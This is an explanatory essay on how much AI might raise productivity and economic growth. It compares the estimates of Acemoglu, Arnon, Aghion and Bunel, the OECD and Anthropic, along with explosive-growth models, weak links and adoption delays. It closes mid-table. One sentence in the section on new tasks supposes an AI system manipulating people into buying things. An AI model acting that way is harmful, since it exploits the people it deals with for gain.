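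The theorem is exact only for very small savings. Suppose the cost of tasks that make up 10% of total costs falls by 80%. If firms need every task in fixed proportions, Amdahl's law applies and productivity rises 8.7%. If firms instead use more of the cheaper tasks, so that these still make up 10% of costs, productivity rises 17%. With a saving of 27%, the two assumptions give gains of 2.8% and 3.2%, so the choice between them hardly matters.

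The formula also fails where prices are far above costs, because spending on a task then doesn't reflect the resources it uses. This could matter for AI, since a few large companies control much of the data and computing power. A product or task that doesn't exist yet has no share of GDP, so the formula gives it a value of zero.

### Acemoglu's four inputs

Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, made the best-known estimate in a draft of April 2024, which a journal published as Acemoglu (2025), *The simple macroeconomics of AI*. He splits each of the formula's two terms in half, which gives four inputs:

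- **Tasks exposed to AI: 19.9% of GDP.** This comes from a 2023 study by Eloundou and colleagues, who rated how much of each task language models could do.
- **Share of those worth automating within ten years: 23%.** Svanberg and colleagues calculated this for computer vision, where AI interprets images, by comparing the cost of a system with the wages it would save.
- **Saving on labour: 27%.** This is the average from two experiments, which found gains of 40% in professional writing and 14% in customer service.
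- **Labour's share of the cost of exposed tasks: 57%.** AI is assumed to save only on labour, not on buildings or machines.

Multiplying the first two figures gives 4.6% of the economy, and multiplying the last two gives a cost saving of 15.4%. Multiplying those results gives a 0.71% increase in TFP, worth roughly $200 billion a year with American GDP at about $30 trillion.

The 0.71% gain is the total after ten years, or about 0.07 percentage points a year. Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) warns readers not to mistake it for 0.71 points a year, though it describes that higher rate as plausible. Dividing 0.07 by labour's share of income gives about 0.12 points of labour productivity growth a year, the low end of Haskel and Corrado's range.

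Acemoglu thinks even this estimate may be too high. Both experiments tested work that is fairly easy to learn. In other exposed tasks, the right decision depends on context, and there is no objective measure of success for AI to learn from. Allowing for these tasks reduces the estimated ten-year gain to less than 0.55%.

### Where the higher estimates come from

The Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, keeps Acemoglu's formula and his 23% but raises the exposed share from 20% to 40%. In *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth*, Arnon (2025) attributes the difference to how Acemoglu read the 2023 ratings. Eloundou and colleagues sorted tasks into five groups and scored each group, giving 0.5 to tasks of which AI could do between 50% and 90%. Acemoglu took 0.5 to mean that AI could do exactly half of a task, and he left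 these tasks out because he counted only those above half. Arnon gets 40% by including them and giving more weight to tasks that AI could almost complete. If Arnon is right, Acemoglu's method should have produced an estimate about twice as large as the one he published, which is the most cited.

If 40% is exposed and nothing else changes, Acemoglu's formula gives 0.14 points a year. Arnon gets a similar result, with TFP 1.5% higher by 2035, or about 0.15 points a year. He starts with a slightly lower saving of 25%, which rises to 40% over the coming decades, and assumes that firms adopt AI gradually. The yearly boost peaks at 0.2 points in 2032 and then fades to less than 0.04, because a firm can automate a task only once. In this method, AI makes the economy permanently larger but hardly changes its long-run growth rate.

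Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, change three of the four inputs and get about ten times Acemoglu's result:

1. They raise the exposed share to 60%, which takes the gain from 0.07 to 0.21 points a year.
2. They raise the share worth automating to 50%, because computing costs have been falling by about 22% a year. The gain becomes 0.46 points.
3. They raise the labour saving to 40%, which brings it to 0.68 points.

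The 60% is the weakest of these inputs. It comes from a study that rated jobs by the abilities they require, and a job can require abilities that AI has but still consist mostly of tasks that AI can't complete. The 40% saving is partly based on a programming experiment that Acemoglu rejected because it tested one narrow task. It also uses the 25% customer-service gain after three months instead of the 14% gain from the first month, which seems fair because firms would keep using the tool. Aghion and Bunel get a range of 0.07 to 1.24 points by using the lowest and highest plausible values for every input.

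*Miracle or Myth?* (2024), an OECD paper by Filippucci, Gal and Schief, estimates that AI will add 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points a year to TFP growth. It applies Acemoglu's approach to each sector, then combines the sectors using a model of the whole economy. According to slides from the OECD's *KI Forum*, the paper assumes a gain of 30% per task, the average of the four most precise studies. That is close to Acemoglu's 27%, so the higher result must come mainly from AI affecting more of the economy. Dividing the ten-year gain by 30% implies that AI affects at least 8% to 20% of the economy, compared with Acemoglu's 4.6%.

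Their later estimates are slightly higher. Filippucci, Gal and colleagues (2025), in *Opportunities and Risks of Artificial Intelligence for Productivity*, give 0.3 to 0.7 points for the United States and up to 50% less for other G7 countries. An abstract reproduced by the Japanese economics blog himaginary (2025), in *奇跡か伝説か?*, puts the top of the range at 0.9 points. The estimates differ between countries partly because of what each country produces, since AI can do more of the work in finance than in farming.

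### Anthropic's estimate from conversations

For *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (November 2025), Anthropic sampled 100,000 conversations and had Claude estimate how long each task would have taken a professional without AI and how long it took with AI. By Claude's estimates, the average task would have taken 1.4 hours without AI, and AI saved about 80% of that time. Anthropic weighted the tasks by working time and wages, counted no gain for tasks missing from the sample, and assumed that the whole economy would adopt AI within ten years. It estimated a gain of 1.8 percentage points a year in labour productivity growth, or about 1.1 points in TFP growth.

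Anthropic measures each gain as the logarithm of the ratio of time without AI to time with it, so an 80% saving counts as ln 5, or 1.61. Ten years at 1.8 points a year is 18%, and dividing that by 1.61 implies that the affected tasks account for roughly 11% of wages. That share is close to Arnon's figure and about a third of Aghion and Bunel's, which suggests that Anthropic's estimate doesn't depend on AI affecting far more of the economy. If AI saved only 25% of the time on those tasks, the gain would fall to about 0.2 points of TFP a year.

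| Estimate | Exposed | Worth automating | Saving on labour | Share of economy affected | TFP points a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 19.9% | 23% | 27% | 4.6% | 0.07 |
| Arnon | 40% | 23%, rising later | 25%, rising to 40% | 9%, rising to 15% | 0.15 on average to 2035 |
| *Miracle or Myth?* | Varies by sector | Varies by scenario | 30% gain per task | At least 8–20%, by division | 0.25–0.6 |
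| Aghion and Bunel | 60% | 50% | 40% | 30% | 0.68 |
| Anthropic | Tasks seen in Claude conversations | All | About 80% | About 11% of wages, by division | 1.1 |

Most of the gap between Acemoglu's estimate and those of the other economists comes from their different figures for the share of the economy affected. The gap between his estimate and Anthropic's comes mainly from their different figures for the saving per task.

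An 80% saving is probably too high as an average for the whole economy. Claude's estimates were based only on the conversation, so they leave out the time people later spent checking and correcting its work. Anthropic notes that randomised trials have mostly found smaller savings, of 56%, 40%, 26% and 14%, and in one case a loss of time. People also tend to use Claude where they expect it to help most, but the calculation applies the saving to every instance of a task.

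Anthropic tested Claude's judgement on 1,000 software jobs with recorded completion times. Claude's estimates had a correlation of 0.44 with the actual times, slightly below the 0.50 for the developers' own estimates. But the test covered only Claude's estimates of how long a job takes people, not its estimates of how much time AI saves.

Hulten's theorem is also less accurate for savings this large. By using logarithms, Anthropic in effect assumes that firms will keep spending the same share of their wage bill on the tasks that AI makes cheaper. If firms instead need tasks in fixed proportions, speeding up 11% of the work fivefold raises labour productivity by about 0.9 points a year, half of Anthropic's estimate of 1.8. Gend's *ChatGPT, Claude and Productivity* reports that Anthropic has since cut its estimate to about 1.0 points to allow for tasks that Claude does unreliably.

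Anthropic does not present the 1.8 points as a forecast. The calculation holds AI's abilities at their 2025 level for ten years, which makes the estimate too low if AI keeps improving. It also assumes universal adoption, which raises the estimate.

### Have better AI systems made the inputs obsolete?

Several of these inputs are based on old AI models. Eloundou and colleagues made their ratings in 2023, and the writing experiment used the original ChatGPT. Since then, METR's time horizon for the best models has risen from minutes to at least 16 hours.

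The 23% estimate of the share worth automating is the most clearly out of date. Aghion and Bunel point out that using it for a whole decade assumes AI will get no cheaper. Svanberg and colleagues themselves project that the share will rise to about 50% in ten years if costs fall 22% a year, and to 80% if costs halve every year. Computer vision is also a poor guide to language models, because a firm may have to build a vision system for a single task but can use one language model for many.

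The exposed share has less room to rise. Arnon estimates that AI could do 76% of the work in office and administrative jobs, but only 9% in construction and 3% in cleaning and maintaining buildings and grounds. Better language models would help little with physical work. Even when Arnon includes tasks where AI can do less than half the work, the exposed share of the economy rises only from 40% to 48%. The share could rise much more if robots became good enough at physical work.

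It is less clear how much the savings have grown. Better models should save more time per task, but Anthropic cites a recent trial on building software features from start to finish that found no time savings. If developers save time writing code but then spend it reviewing what the AI wrote, they gain little overall.

With more generous inputs (48% of the economy exposed, 80% of that worth automating and a 40% cost saving), Acemoglu's formula gives 0.88 percentage points a year. Doubling the saving to 80% gives 1.75 points, though the formula is unreliable for savings that large. Either would be a historic improvement, since American TFP has grown by less than 1% a year since the early 2000s. But fitting 50 years of ordinary growth into ten would take growth of more than 10% a year, and doing existing tasks more cheaply would add far less than that.

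Official forecasters remain near the bottom of the range. In February 2026 the Congressional Budget Office, which makes economic projections for the US Congress, expected AI to raise annual TFP growth by 0.1 percentage points over the next decade, according to Third Way's *How Will AI Impact the Federal Budget*.

### New products, new tasks and faster research

The main criticism of Acemoglu's paper concerns what its formula leaves out. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* objects that he claims to assess AI's effect on the whole economy but dismisses the most important ways it could raise growth, some in a single sentence. Arnon, Anthropic, and Aghion and Bunel acknowledge similar omissions in their own estimates. An estimate based on the tasks of an 1890s factory would have missed the largest gains from electricity, which came when owners rearranged production around small motors instead of using electricity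 to drive the old machinery.

Faster research may be the largest effect these estimates omit. If AI doubled the rate at which technology improves, TFP could grow by up to another percentage point a year, which is more than every estimate in the table except Anthropic's. A lasting increase in the flow of ideas would also raise growth year after year, whereas automating a task raises output once.

Acemoglu answers mainly that his estimate covers only ten years, and that AI-driven science is unlikely to have large economic effects that soon. The record in medicine supports him, since even rentosertib is not expected to win approval before 2029. Aghion and Bunel, who are more optimistic, also say that the timing is highly uncertain and that scientists still have to test the millions of new materials AI has suggested. But the argument is weaker for software and online services, which a company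 can sell as soon as they work.

Acemoglu also argues that new tasks are not always good for people, and Cunningham (2025), who compares published growth forecasts, notes that he allows for AI tasks with "negative social value". A system that manipulates people into buying things could raise GDP and still leave them worse off, so this argument doesn't show that new tasks will add little to GDP.

Estimates based on earlier technologies can include the missing effects, because the measured gains from those technologies came from new products and reorganisation as well as cheaper tasks. Aghion and Bunel calculate that AI would add 1.3 percentage points a year to productivity growth if it matched electricity in Europe in the 1920s, and 0.8 if it matched computers and the internet in the United States from the mid-1990s. In a 2026 talk announced by the Canadian research institute MS2Discovery,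 Haskel uses investment in software, data and research to estimate a gain of up to 1 point a year for the United States and about 0.3 for Europe. These figures are well above Acemoglu's, but they assume that AI will affect growth much as earlier technologies did, so they can't be used to test the claim that it will do far more.

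## Models in which growth explodes, and what could stop it

Estimates of a percentage point or so assume that AI takes over some tasks while people keep doing the rest. If AI could do nearly everything, output in many standard growth models would grow faster and faster, eventually by 30% a year or more. But some economists who also let AI automate both production and research get growth of only 2.5% in 2075.

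### Why growth is steady today

If a country doubles its machines but not its workers, output rises by only 26% in the usual formula, where capital earns about a third of income, because there is nobody to run the extra machines. A country that keeps saving the same share of its output eventually spends all its savings on replacing worn-out machines. Better ideas can keep growth going, but as ideas get harder to find, that takes ever more researchers. Economists call capital "accumulable" because a richer country can buy more machines, but it can't add workers in the same way.

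AI that could do any job would make labour accumulable too:

1. Output pays for chips, electricity and robots that do the work of extra people.
2. These AI workers run extra machines, so output no longer runs into a shortage of labour.
3. Some of them do research, which raises what every worker and machine can produce.
4. The extra output pays for a larger round of investment.

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, work out when this cycle speeds up. Suppose that doubling all machines and AI workers multiplies output by 2^β, and that doubling total research improves technology by a factor of 2^*r*. (In the idea production function, *r* is λ/(1 − φ).) Growth accelerates if

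β + *r* > 1

If two identical factories produce exactly twice as much as one, β is 1. Erdil and Besiroglu use data from Bloom and colleagues to estimate that *r* is about 0.32 for the US economy. At that value, growth would accelerate if β were above 0.68, so even a serious shortage of land or minerals might not prevent it.

In an invented example with β = 1 and *r* = 0.32, each round of doubling multiplies output by 2^1.32, or about 2.5. The next round needs twice as much investment, but the country has 2.5 times the output to pay for it, so the round takes 20% less time.

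| Round | Length if the first takes 20 years | Yearly growth | Length if the first takes 5 years | Yearly growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 years | 4.7% | 5 years | 20% |
| 2 | 16 years | 5.9% | 4 years | 26% |
| 3 | 12.8 years | 7.4% | 3.2 years | 33% |
| 4 | 10.3 years | 9.3% | 2.6 years | 43% |

Both economies meet the condition, but the faster one passes 30% growth after nine years and the slower one after more than 80, so accelerating growth can still be slow for a lifetime. The starting speed depends largely on how much an AI worker costs.

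### The price of an AI worker

Even without any new ideas, Erdil and Besiroglu argue, output could grow 30% a year if AI workers were cheap enough for their number to grow that fast. Using figures for the US economy, they calculate that an AI worker must cost no more than

$150,000 × *s*^(10/7)

where *s* is the share of output that the country saves. They combine the price of AI chips with an estimate that the brain performs the equivalent of 10^15 calculations a second, and get a cost of about $15,000 per worker. The country would then have to save 20% of its output, which is ordinary for a rich country.

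This result depends heavily on the inputs. If matching a brain takes ten times as much computing, an AI worker costs $150,000 and the country would have to save everything it produces. Falling chip prices could offset that difference in about eight years if they keep halving every two and a half years. The $15,000 figure also leaves out robots. Erdil and Besiroglu put the cost of an industrial robot for a job such as spot welding at about $100,000. If every AI worker needed one, the required saving rate would be 83%. The real requirement would be lower because office work needs no robots and a robot can work three shifts, but cheap computing alone would not make physical work such as building or nursing cheap.

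Erdil and Besiroglu also consider a case in which people remain essential. If AI made 90% of tasks almost free, and all the workers and machines that did them moved to the other 10%, output would rise 100-fold, assuming an elasticity of substitution of one half. If that took less than 17 years, growth would average more than 30% a year over that period, even if it later returned to normal. They consider this their weakest argument, because nobody knows what share of tasks AI would leave to people.

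They then judge each of nine objections unlikely or very unlikely to prevent explosive growth. They conclude that explosive growth by 2100 is about as likely as not if AI can do nearly all work, and that odds below 20% would be unreasonably low. These odds are their own judgement rather than a model's output, and several objections could hold at once if, for example, superhuman intelligence turned out to be less useful than expected.

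*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports that Tom Davidson used a similar argument in a 2021 study and tentatively gave a 30% chance of explosive growth this century, given sufficiently advanced AI. The paper also cites a review by Philip Trammell and Anton Korinek, who found models that predict anything from a moderate acceleration to output that becomes infinite on a particular date. According to the paper, the fastest growth in that review can occur when AI automates both production and research. Infinite output is physically impossible, so any model that produces it must fail at some point, though it might fail only after output had grown a thousandfold.

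Models in which AI replaces workers do not always produce explosive growth. The research institute RAND ran many simulations with varying inputs to compare AI that fully replaces workers with AI that only assists them. Full replacement added an average of 3.8 percentage points a year to GDP growth, with a median of 2.6. RAND treats this as an upper bound because it assumes that developers manage to make such AI safe.

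### Epoch's simulation

*GATE* (Epoch AI, 2025) simulates the world economy in much more detail. It starts with $110 trillion of yearly output and 3.6 billion workers. Each year an imaginary planner divides output among consumption, ordinary capital, computer hardware, and research into better chips and software. More computing power automates more tasks and runs more AI workers. The default elasticity of substitution between tasks is about 0.6, and people whose tasks AI takes over move immediately to the remaining tasks.

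In the default simulation in Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux*, growth may pass 20% a year when AI has automated only 30% of tasks. Growth above 30% a year requires automating roughly 50% to 70% of tasks. A sceptical podcast, *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, notes that world GDP grows 23% in 2027 in the default scenario, nearly eight times its usual rate.

The date is hard to take seriously. By default, the planner knows in advance how automation will go and counts all the benefits of research, including those that a private company could not charge for. In the model, AI workers also need no robots. Epoch AI's *Announcing GATE* acknowledges that this leads to unrealistic results, such as 20% of world output going to AI investment immediately. In the other direction, the simulation leaves out all technological progress outside AI, including any that AI scientists might make.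 *GATE* is more useful for showing how growth responds to automation than for predicting when either will happen.

### Weak links

Economists who expect slower growth point out that most kinds of work depend on other work. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, gives the example of a computer that can invert a matrix very quickly while a person still has to decide which matrix to invert. He calls such steps weak links because they limit the whole process.

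Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, calculate what happens if AI makes one group of tasks infinitely productive and leaves everything else unchanged. If those tasks account for a share *s* of the economy, and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is σ, output rises to

(1 / (1 − *s*))^(σ/(1 − σ))

times its old level. When σ is one half, this is simply 1/(1 − *s*), the same ceiling as in Amdahl's law. Software is about 2% of the American economy, so infinitely productive software would raise output to 1/0.98, or 1.02 times its old level. Automating half the economy would double output, and automating 95% would multiply it by 20.

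| Share made infinitely productive | σ = 0.3 (Jones and Tonetti) | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.61 (*GATE*) | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | × 1.01 | × 1.02 | × 1.03 | × 1.06 |
| 50% | × 1.3 | × 2 | × 2.9 | × 8 |
| 95% | × 3.6 | × 20 | × 100 | × 8,000 |

The choice of σ hardly matters for software but matters enormously when AI does almost everything. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3, the average in one review of past estimates, while Epoch relies on another review, which gives a range of 0.45 to 0.87. Both reviews cover substitution between capital and labour, not between tasks. Jones and Tonetti argue that the figure for tasks must be lower, because firms can also replace labour with capital by automating more tasks. This is a good reason to prefer a value below Epoch's, but nobody has measured σ in an economy where AI does most of the work.

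Their formula also assumes that workers whose tasks are automated stay idle. Jones and Tonetti estimate that automating all cognitive work, which they put at a third of GDP, would raise output by less than 20%. If the people who had done that work moved to the remaining tasks and were as productive there as the existing workers and machines, the gain would be nearly 80%. Erdil and Besiroglu get a 100-fold gain from automating 90% of tasks, compared with tenfold under the formula, because they assume that workers move in this way. Many office workers could not quickly become electricians or nurses, so the actual gain would probably fall between the estimates with and without such moves.

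The economist William Baumol described a related effect, now known as Baumol's cost disease. Performing a string quartet takes as many musicians and as much time as it did 200 years ago, but musicians' pay has risen because they could otherwise take better-paid jobs. Work that doesn't become more productive therefore gets more expensive and takes up a growing share of spending.

This can end a boom even if technology keeps improving. Suppose productivity grows 30% a year in half the economy and 1% in the other half, workers can't move between them, and σ is one half. Output grows 15.5% in the first year. Ten years later, the fast half's goods have become so cheap that they account for only 7% of spending, and growth has fallen to about 3%.

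Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones built this effect into a model of AI and economic growth. According to Erdil and Besiroglu, the three showed that growth can stay limited even when automation is nearly complete. But growth can explode in the model if AI fully automates both production and research.

The record of computers fits the weak-link account. Jones and Tonetti report that a chip now holds about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. But the share of business income that goes to computers fell from 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%, as expected with an elasticity below 1. The economist William Nordhaus has proposed empirical tests for an approaching singularity, and this share is a natural measure to watch. If it rose for many years while computing kept getting cheaper, the weak-link argument would be hard to defend. However, past computers could not do most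 human jobs, so their record can't show what will happen with AI that can.

### How slow an explosion can be

Jones and Tonetti also estimate how much automation contributed to past growth. They conclude that American businesses would have lost at least 87% of their TFP growth if they had automated no more tasks after 1950, even with machines still improving at the tasks already automated. To measure automation, they asked ChatGPT which tasks machines had taken over and when, which they call a "heroic measurement". If the true rate of automation was half as high, machines may hardly have improved faster than people did.

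They then simulate two futures. If automation continues as it has across American business, growth reaches only 2.5% in 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than they would have been without acceleration. If machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6% by 2030 and is close to 10% by 2040. Income then becomes infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. If some tasks do, growth eventually falls to the rate at which people get better at them, which Jones and Tonetti assume is 0.5% a year.

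Jones and Tonetti's paper is a preliminary draft, and they warn that the numbers may change. *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a reply from a blogger who heard Jones speak, gives the fastest case as 13% by 2040, presumably from another version of the paper. The blogger expects at least 30% by then, believing that automation will come earlier than Jones is willing to imagine. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes their disagreement largely to economists' belief in weak links. But the blogger's objection is about the pace of automation, and the difference between Jones and Tonetti's simulations shows how much that pace matters.

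### Energy, factories, laws and human company

Explosive growth would also need physical resources. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that the Earth receives about a thousand times as much energy from the sun as people use, and that cities and other built-up areas cover only 1.5% of habitable land. Even if output needed land in fixed proportion, it could grow more than 60-fold before it used all the habitable land. At 30% a year that would take 16 years, so growth could be explosive, though perhaps only briefly. In practice people would not build on all that land, and the speed at which people and robots can build power stations and mines is likely to limit growth long before the supply of sunlight does.

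The same goes for factories. In Jones and Tonetti's simulation, people invest 20% of output and 5% of capital wears out each year. That rate of investment can maintain capital worth two and a half years of output at 3% growth, but only seven months' worth at 30% growth, so each factory would have to produce more than four times as much. Running factories day and night would help, and so would saving more. Erdil and Besiroglu note that China has sustained growth of about 10% a year and has reached 15% for short periods, so 30% would be only twice the record. But China could import machines and copy methods that already existed elsewhere, which the world as a whole cannot do.

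Governments could slow all this down. Erdil and Besiroglu doubt they would do so for decades, because AI would bring enormous wealth and military power. They note that England banned exports of machinery and the emigration of skilled workers during the Industrial Revolution, but smugglers got both out anyway. That is weak evidence, because England was trying to keep the machines from foreigners, not to limit their use in its own factories. Governments have been much better at restricting what people do within their own borders. A country could also limit growth without banning AI. If laws require a person to approve each treatment or building plan, those approvals become weak links.

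People may also want other people to do certain work. Chess programs beat every human, but fans still watch human tournaments. Erdil and Besiroglu guess that people would insist on a human for 5% to 10% of tasks. They calculate that output would rise eightfold even if the figure were 25% and σ only a third. This again assumes that everyone moves into the remaining human jobs. If nobody moved, output would only double, which is growth of about 7% a year if it takes ten years.

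AI that people can't trust would have a similar effect, because people would still have to make important decisions themselves. Erdil and Besiroglu accept that explosive growth might well not happen if this left a quarter of tasks to people and σ were a third.

### What separates 3% growth from 30%

A rough calculation shows how much each assumption matters. Suppose AI can do 30% of people's tasks at almost no cost, and labour accounts for 65% of output, as in *GATE*. The table shows how much this would add to yearly growth, before any extra investment in ordinary capital.

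| Elasticity between tasks | Do freed workers move? | Added growth if it takes 3 years | If it takes 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.61 (*GATE*) | Yes | 22% a year | 6% a year |
| 0.61 | No | 13% | 4% |
| 0.3 (Jones and Tonetti) | Yes | 12% | 3% |
| 0.3 | No | 3% | 1% |

Three assumptions separate Epoch's result from an ordinary boom: how easily one task can substitute for another, whether workers can change jobs, and how quickly AI takes over tasks. The pace of automation matters most for sustained growth, because each wave raises output only once.

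Jones and Tonetti's equations show how fast machines would have to take over tasks to sustain a given rate of growth. At an elasticity of 0.3, and with enough new capital, 3% growth in output per worker requires machines to take over about 2% of the remaining human tasks each year. Jones and Tonetti estimate that the rate in American businesses has been 1.7% a year since 1950. Growth of 30% would require about 17% a year, which would halve the set of tasks only people can do roughly every four years. Even at *GATE*'s higher elasticity, 30% growth would require that set to halve about every seven years. In the computer industry, it has halved about every 17 years.

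The forecast of 30% growth therefore requires AI to keep taking over human work, including physical work and jobs that the law now reserves for people, several times faster than machines have even in the computer industry. If AI can do only 95% of the work, growth can be very fast for a while but then slows to the pace of the remaining 5%. If AI can do all of it, the weak links disappear and only physical limits on growth remain.

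Slow growth in the next few years would not tell us which of these will happen. When tasks depend on one another, the last ones to be automated bring the largest gains. In Jones and Tonetti's slower simulation, an economy heading for an explosion and one heading for stagnation look the same for 75 years.

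## How long adoption takes, and what productivity data show

Models of explosive growth mostly assume that businesses use AI as soon as it can do a job more cheaply than a person. But businesses took decades to benefit much from steam engines, electric motors and computers, largely because they had to reorganise their work first. Americans have started using AI much faster than that, but US growth figures, which clearly reflect the boom in building data centres, don't yet clearly show any gain from using AI.

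### Why steam and electricity paid off late

Thomas Edison opened his first power stations in 1882. In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), the economic historian Paul David pointed out that by 1900 electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the power that drove machines in American factories. Manufacturing productivity didn't surge until the 1920s, four decades after Edison's stations opened.

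A steam-powered factory had one large engine that turned long shafts, and belts connected the shafts to each machine. Owners stacked the machines on several floors to keep them near the engine, and a breakdown could stop the whole factory. The first owners to electrify often just replaced the steam engine with a big electric motor and kept the shafts and belts, which saved some fuel but changed little else. Most of the gain came later, when owners gave each machine its own motor. They could then stop one machine without stopping the rest, and arrange the machines in the order of the work in cheaper single-storey buildings. David calculated that the spread of these motors could account for about half of the acceleration in manufacturing's TFP growth in the 1920s.

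Factory owners had good reasons to delay electrification. Their old factories still made money, electricity was expensive until large power stations became common, and few engineers knew how to design the new kind of factory. The fastest-growing industries electrified first because they were building new factories anyway.

Steam took even longer. James Watt patented his improved engine in 1769, but the economic historian Nicholas Crafts estimated in 2004 that steam added almost nothing to British productivity growth before 1830. Its contribution peaked at about 0.4 percentage points a year between 1850 and 1870. The delay was due partly to slow adopters and partly to the engines themselves. Early engines burned so much coal that a water wheel was often cheaper, so many mill owners were right to wait for a better one. The wait for better technology could be much shorter with AI, which is improving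 far faster than steam engines did.

Computers followed a similar path. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." Economists now call this the Solow paradox. US labour productivity was then growing by about 1.5% a year. It grew by nearly 3% a year from 1995 to 2004, and then growth slowed again. The faster growth began about 25 years after the first microprocessor.

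The economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn (2010) studied 15 technologies in 166 countries and found that countries adopted a technology an average of 45 years after its invention, with shorter delays for newer ones. Karger and colleagues cite their work as evidence that even the most powerful technologies can take decades to change an economy. But much of that delay was the time a technology took to reach a country at all, whereas anyone with an internet connection can try a new chatbot within days. The delay that matters for AI is the one David described, between a company's first use of a technology and the reorganisation that makes it profitable.

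### Investment that the statistics miss

Official statistics mostly don't count the work of reorganising as investment. Statisticians record an asset when a company buys a machine, but when its employees spend a year redesigning procedures, cleaning up data and training colleagues, statisticians record the hours worked and little or no output. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson (2021) argue that this makes productivity look too low when a new technology arrives and too high later. They call this the productivity J-curve because measured productivity dips before it rises.

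Suppose a company has 100 employees who each produce $100,000 of services a year. For two years, ten of them stop serving customers to rebuild the company's procedures around AI. In the third year they return to their old jobs, and the new procedures make everyone 10% more productive. The table values the ten employees' project work at what they would otherwise have produced.

| Year | Measured output | Output including the project | Measured productivity growth | True growth |
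|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | $10m | $10m | | |
| 1 | $9m | $10m | −10% | 0% |
| 2 | $9m | $10m | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | $11m | $11m | +22% | +10% |

The distortion is smaller across a whole economy, and it depends on whether this hidden investment is growing. If companies spend 2% of all working hours on such projects this year, up from 1% last year, measured productivity growth will be about one percentage point too low. If the share stays at 2% next year, the projects will hardly affect measured growth. The J-curve can therefore hide gains from AI only while companies keep increasing the share of hours they spend on reorganising.

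The error can still become large over time. When Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson included hidden investment related to computers and software, they estimated that the level of American TFP at the end of 2017 was 15.9% higher than the official figure.

Early data can't refute this explanation, because the company's figures for the first two years would have been the same if its new procedures had been useless.

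### Does AI spread faster because it is software?

Narayanan and Kapoor, the Princeton computer scientists who warned that AI could slow science, expect AI to follow the older pattern. Their *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) distinguishes inventing better AI methods from developing useful products, and both from the slower process of people and organisations changing how they work. By "normal" they mean that AI's effects will take decades, especially where mistakes are dangerous and organisations have to be cautious. The word doesn't mean unimportant, since they also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies.

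Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish between how many people use AI and how much they use it. A survey in August 2024 found that 40% of American adults used generative AI, which produces text, images or code. Narayanan and Kapoor noted that this use accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

Optimists reply that AI should spread faster than electricity because it is software. Most offices already have the computers and internet connections they need, whereas factories had to tear out shafts and belts to make full use of electric motors. Unlike those motors, AI may also help to install itself, since an agent can read a company's documents, learn its procedures and write the code that connects it to old databases.

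The number of users supports the optimists. *Tracking AI's Contribution to GDP Growth* (Rubinton and Patro, 2026) reports that 55% of Americans and 37% of American workers used generative AI by August 2025, less than three years after ChatGPT's release. By comparison, electric motors took about four decades to provide half of the power in factories.

But most of this use is light. A Gallup poll from June 2025, reported in Mint's *Behind job weakness are hints of a productivity revival*, found that 19% of employees used AI at least a few times a week. *How much is AI contributing to US economic growth?*, by Knightley (2026), an economist at the bank ING, cites data from two American banks suggesting that only 2–3% of households pay for AI tools, typically $20 to $30 a month. Free versions may be good enough for most people, but few seem to value AI enough to pay for it as they would for a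 phone contract.

Businesses have adopted AI more slowly than individuals have. The US Census Bureau regularly asks companies whether they have used AI in the past two weeks. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis reported in August 2026 that the share answering yes had risen from 18% to 22% in eight months. At that pace it would take almost another ten years to reach 80%, though new technologies often spread fastest midway through adoption. The survey counts a company of five people the same as one of 50,000. Larger companies generally use AI more, so the share of workers at companies with AI is probably higher than 22%.

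The Federal Reserve Board note *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026) points out that the Census figures don't measure how intensively companies use AI. Other surveys it cites, including one of corporate executives, suggest that use remains shallow even where many companies report using AI. It adds that extending AI from one task to a whole workflow often requires expensive connections to a company's own systems.

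AI agents could greatly reduce the technical part of that cost. They are less likely to help decide who is responsible for a mistake or persuade a department to give up its old procedures. Companies founded around AI avoid much of this problem, as the new factories of the 1920s did. If they quickly took customers from older companies, AI could spread through the economy even if the older companies were slow to change.

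### From a faster task to a richer economy

Randomised trials measure how much time AI saves on single tasks, but much of that gain does not reach a company's sales. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026).

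Amdahl's law can account for the gap between activity and releases. If coding had made up 36% of the work and became 2.8 times faster, while everything else took as long as before, releases would rise 30%. The rest of the work includes deciding what to build, reviewing code and testing it. The 36% figure is only a rough guide, because the calculation uses the largest increase, 180%, and some of the extra code may have been unnecessary.

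Downloads matter more to the economy than the number of releases. People have limited time to try new programs, so doubling the supply of software doesn't double its use. A company that can't sell more software could still gain by producing the same amount with fewer developers, but the saving would appear in its costs, not its releases.

An invented example shows how a large gain on one task becomes a tiny one for a country.

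| Step | Assumption | Labour saved |
|---|---|---|
| Writing code | AI cuts the time by 40% | 40% of coding time |
| The developer's week | Coding takes a quarter of it | 10% of a developer's time |
| Checking | Reviewing and fixing AI's code takes back half the saving | 5% of a developer's time |
| The company | Developers earn a tenth of its wages | 0.5% of its wage bill |
| The economy | Companies paying a fifth of all wages use AI this way | 0.1% of all wages |

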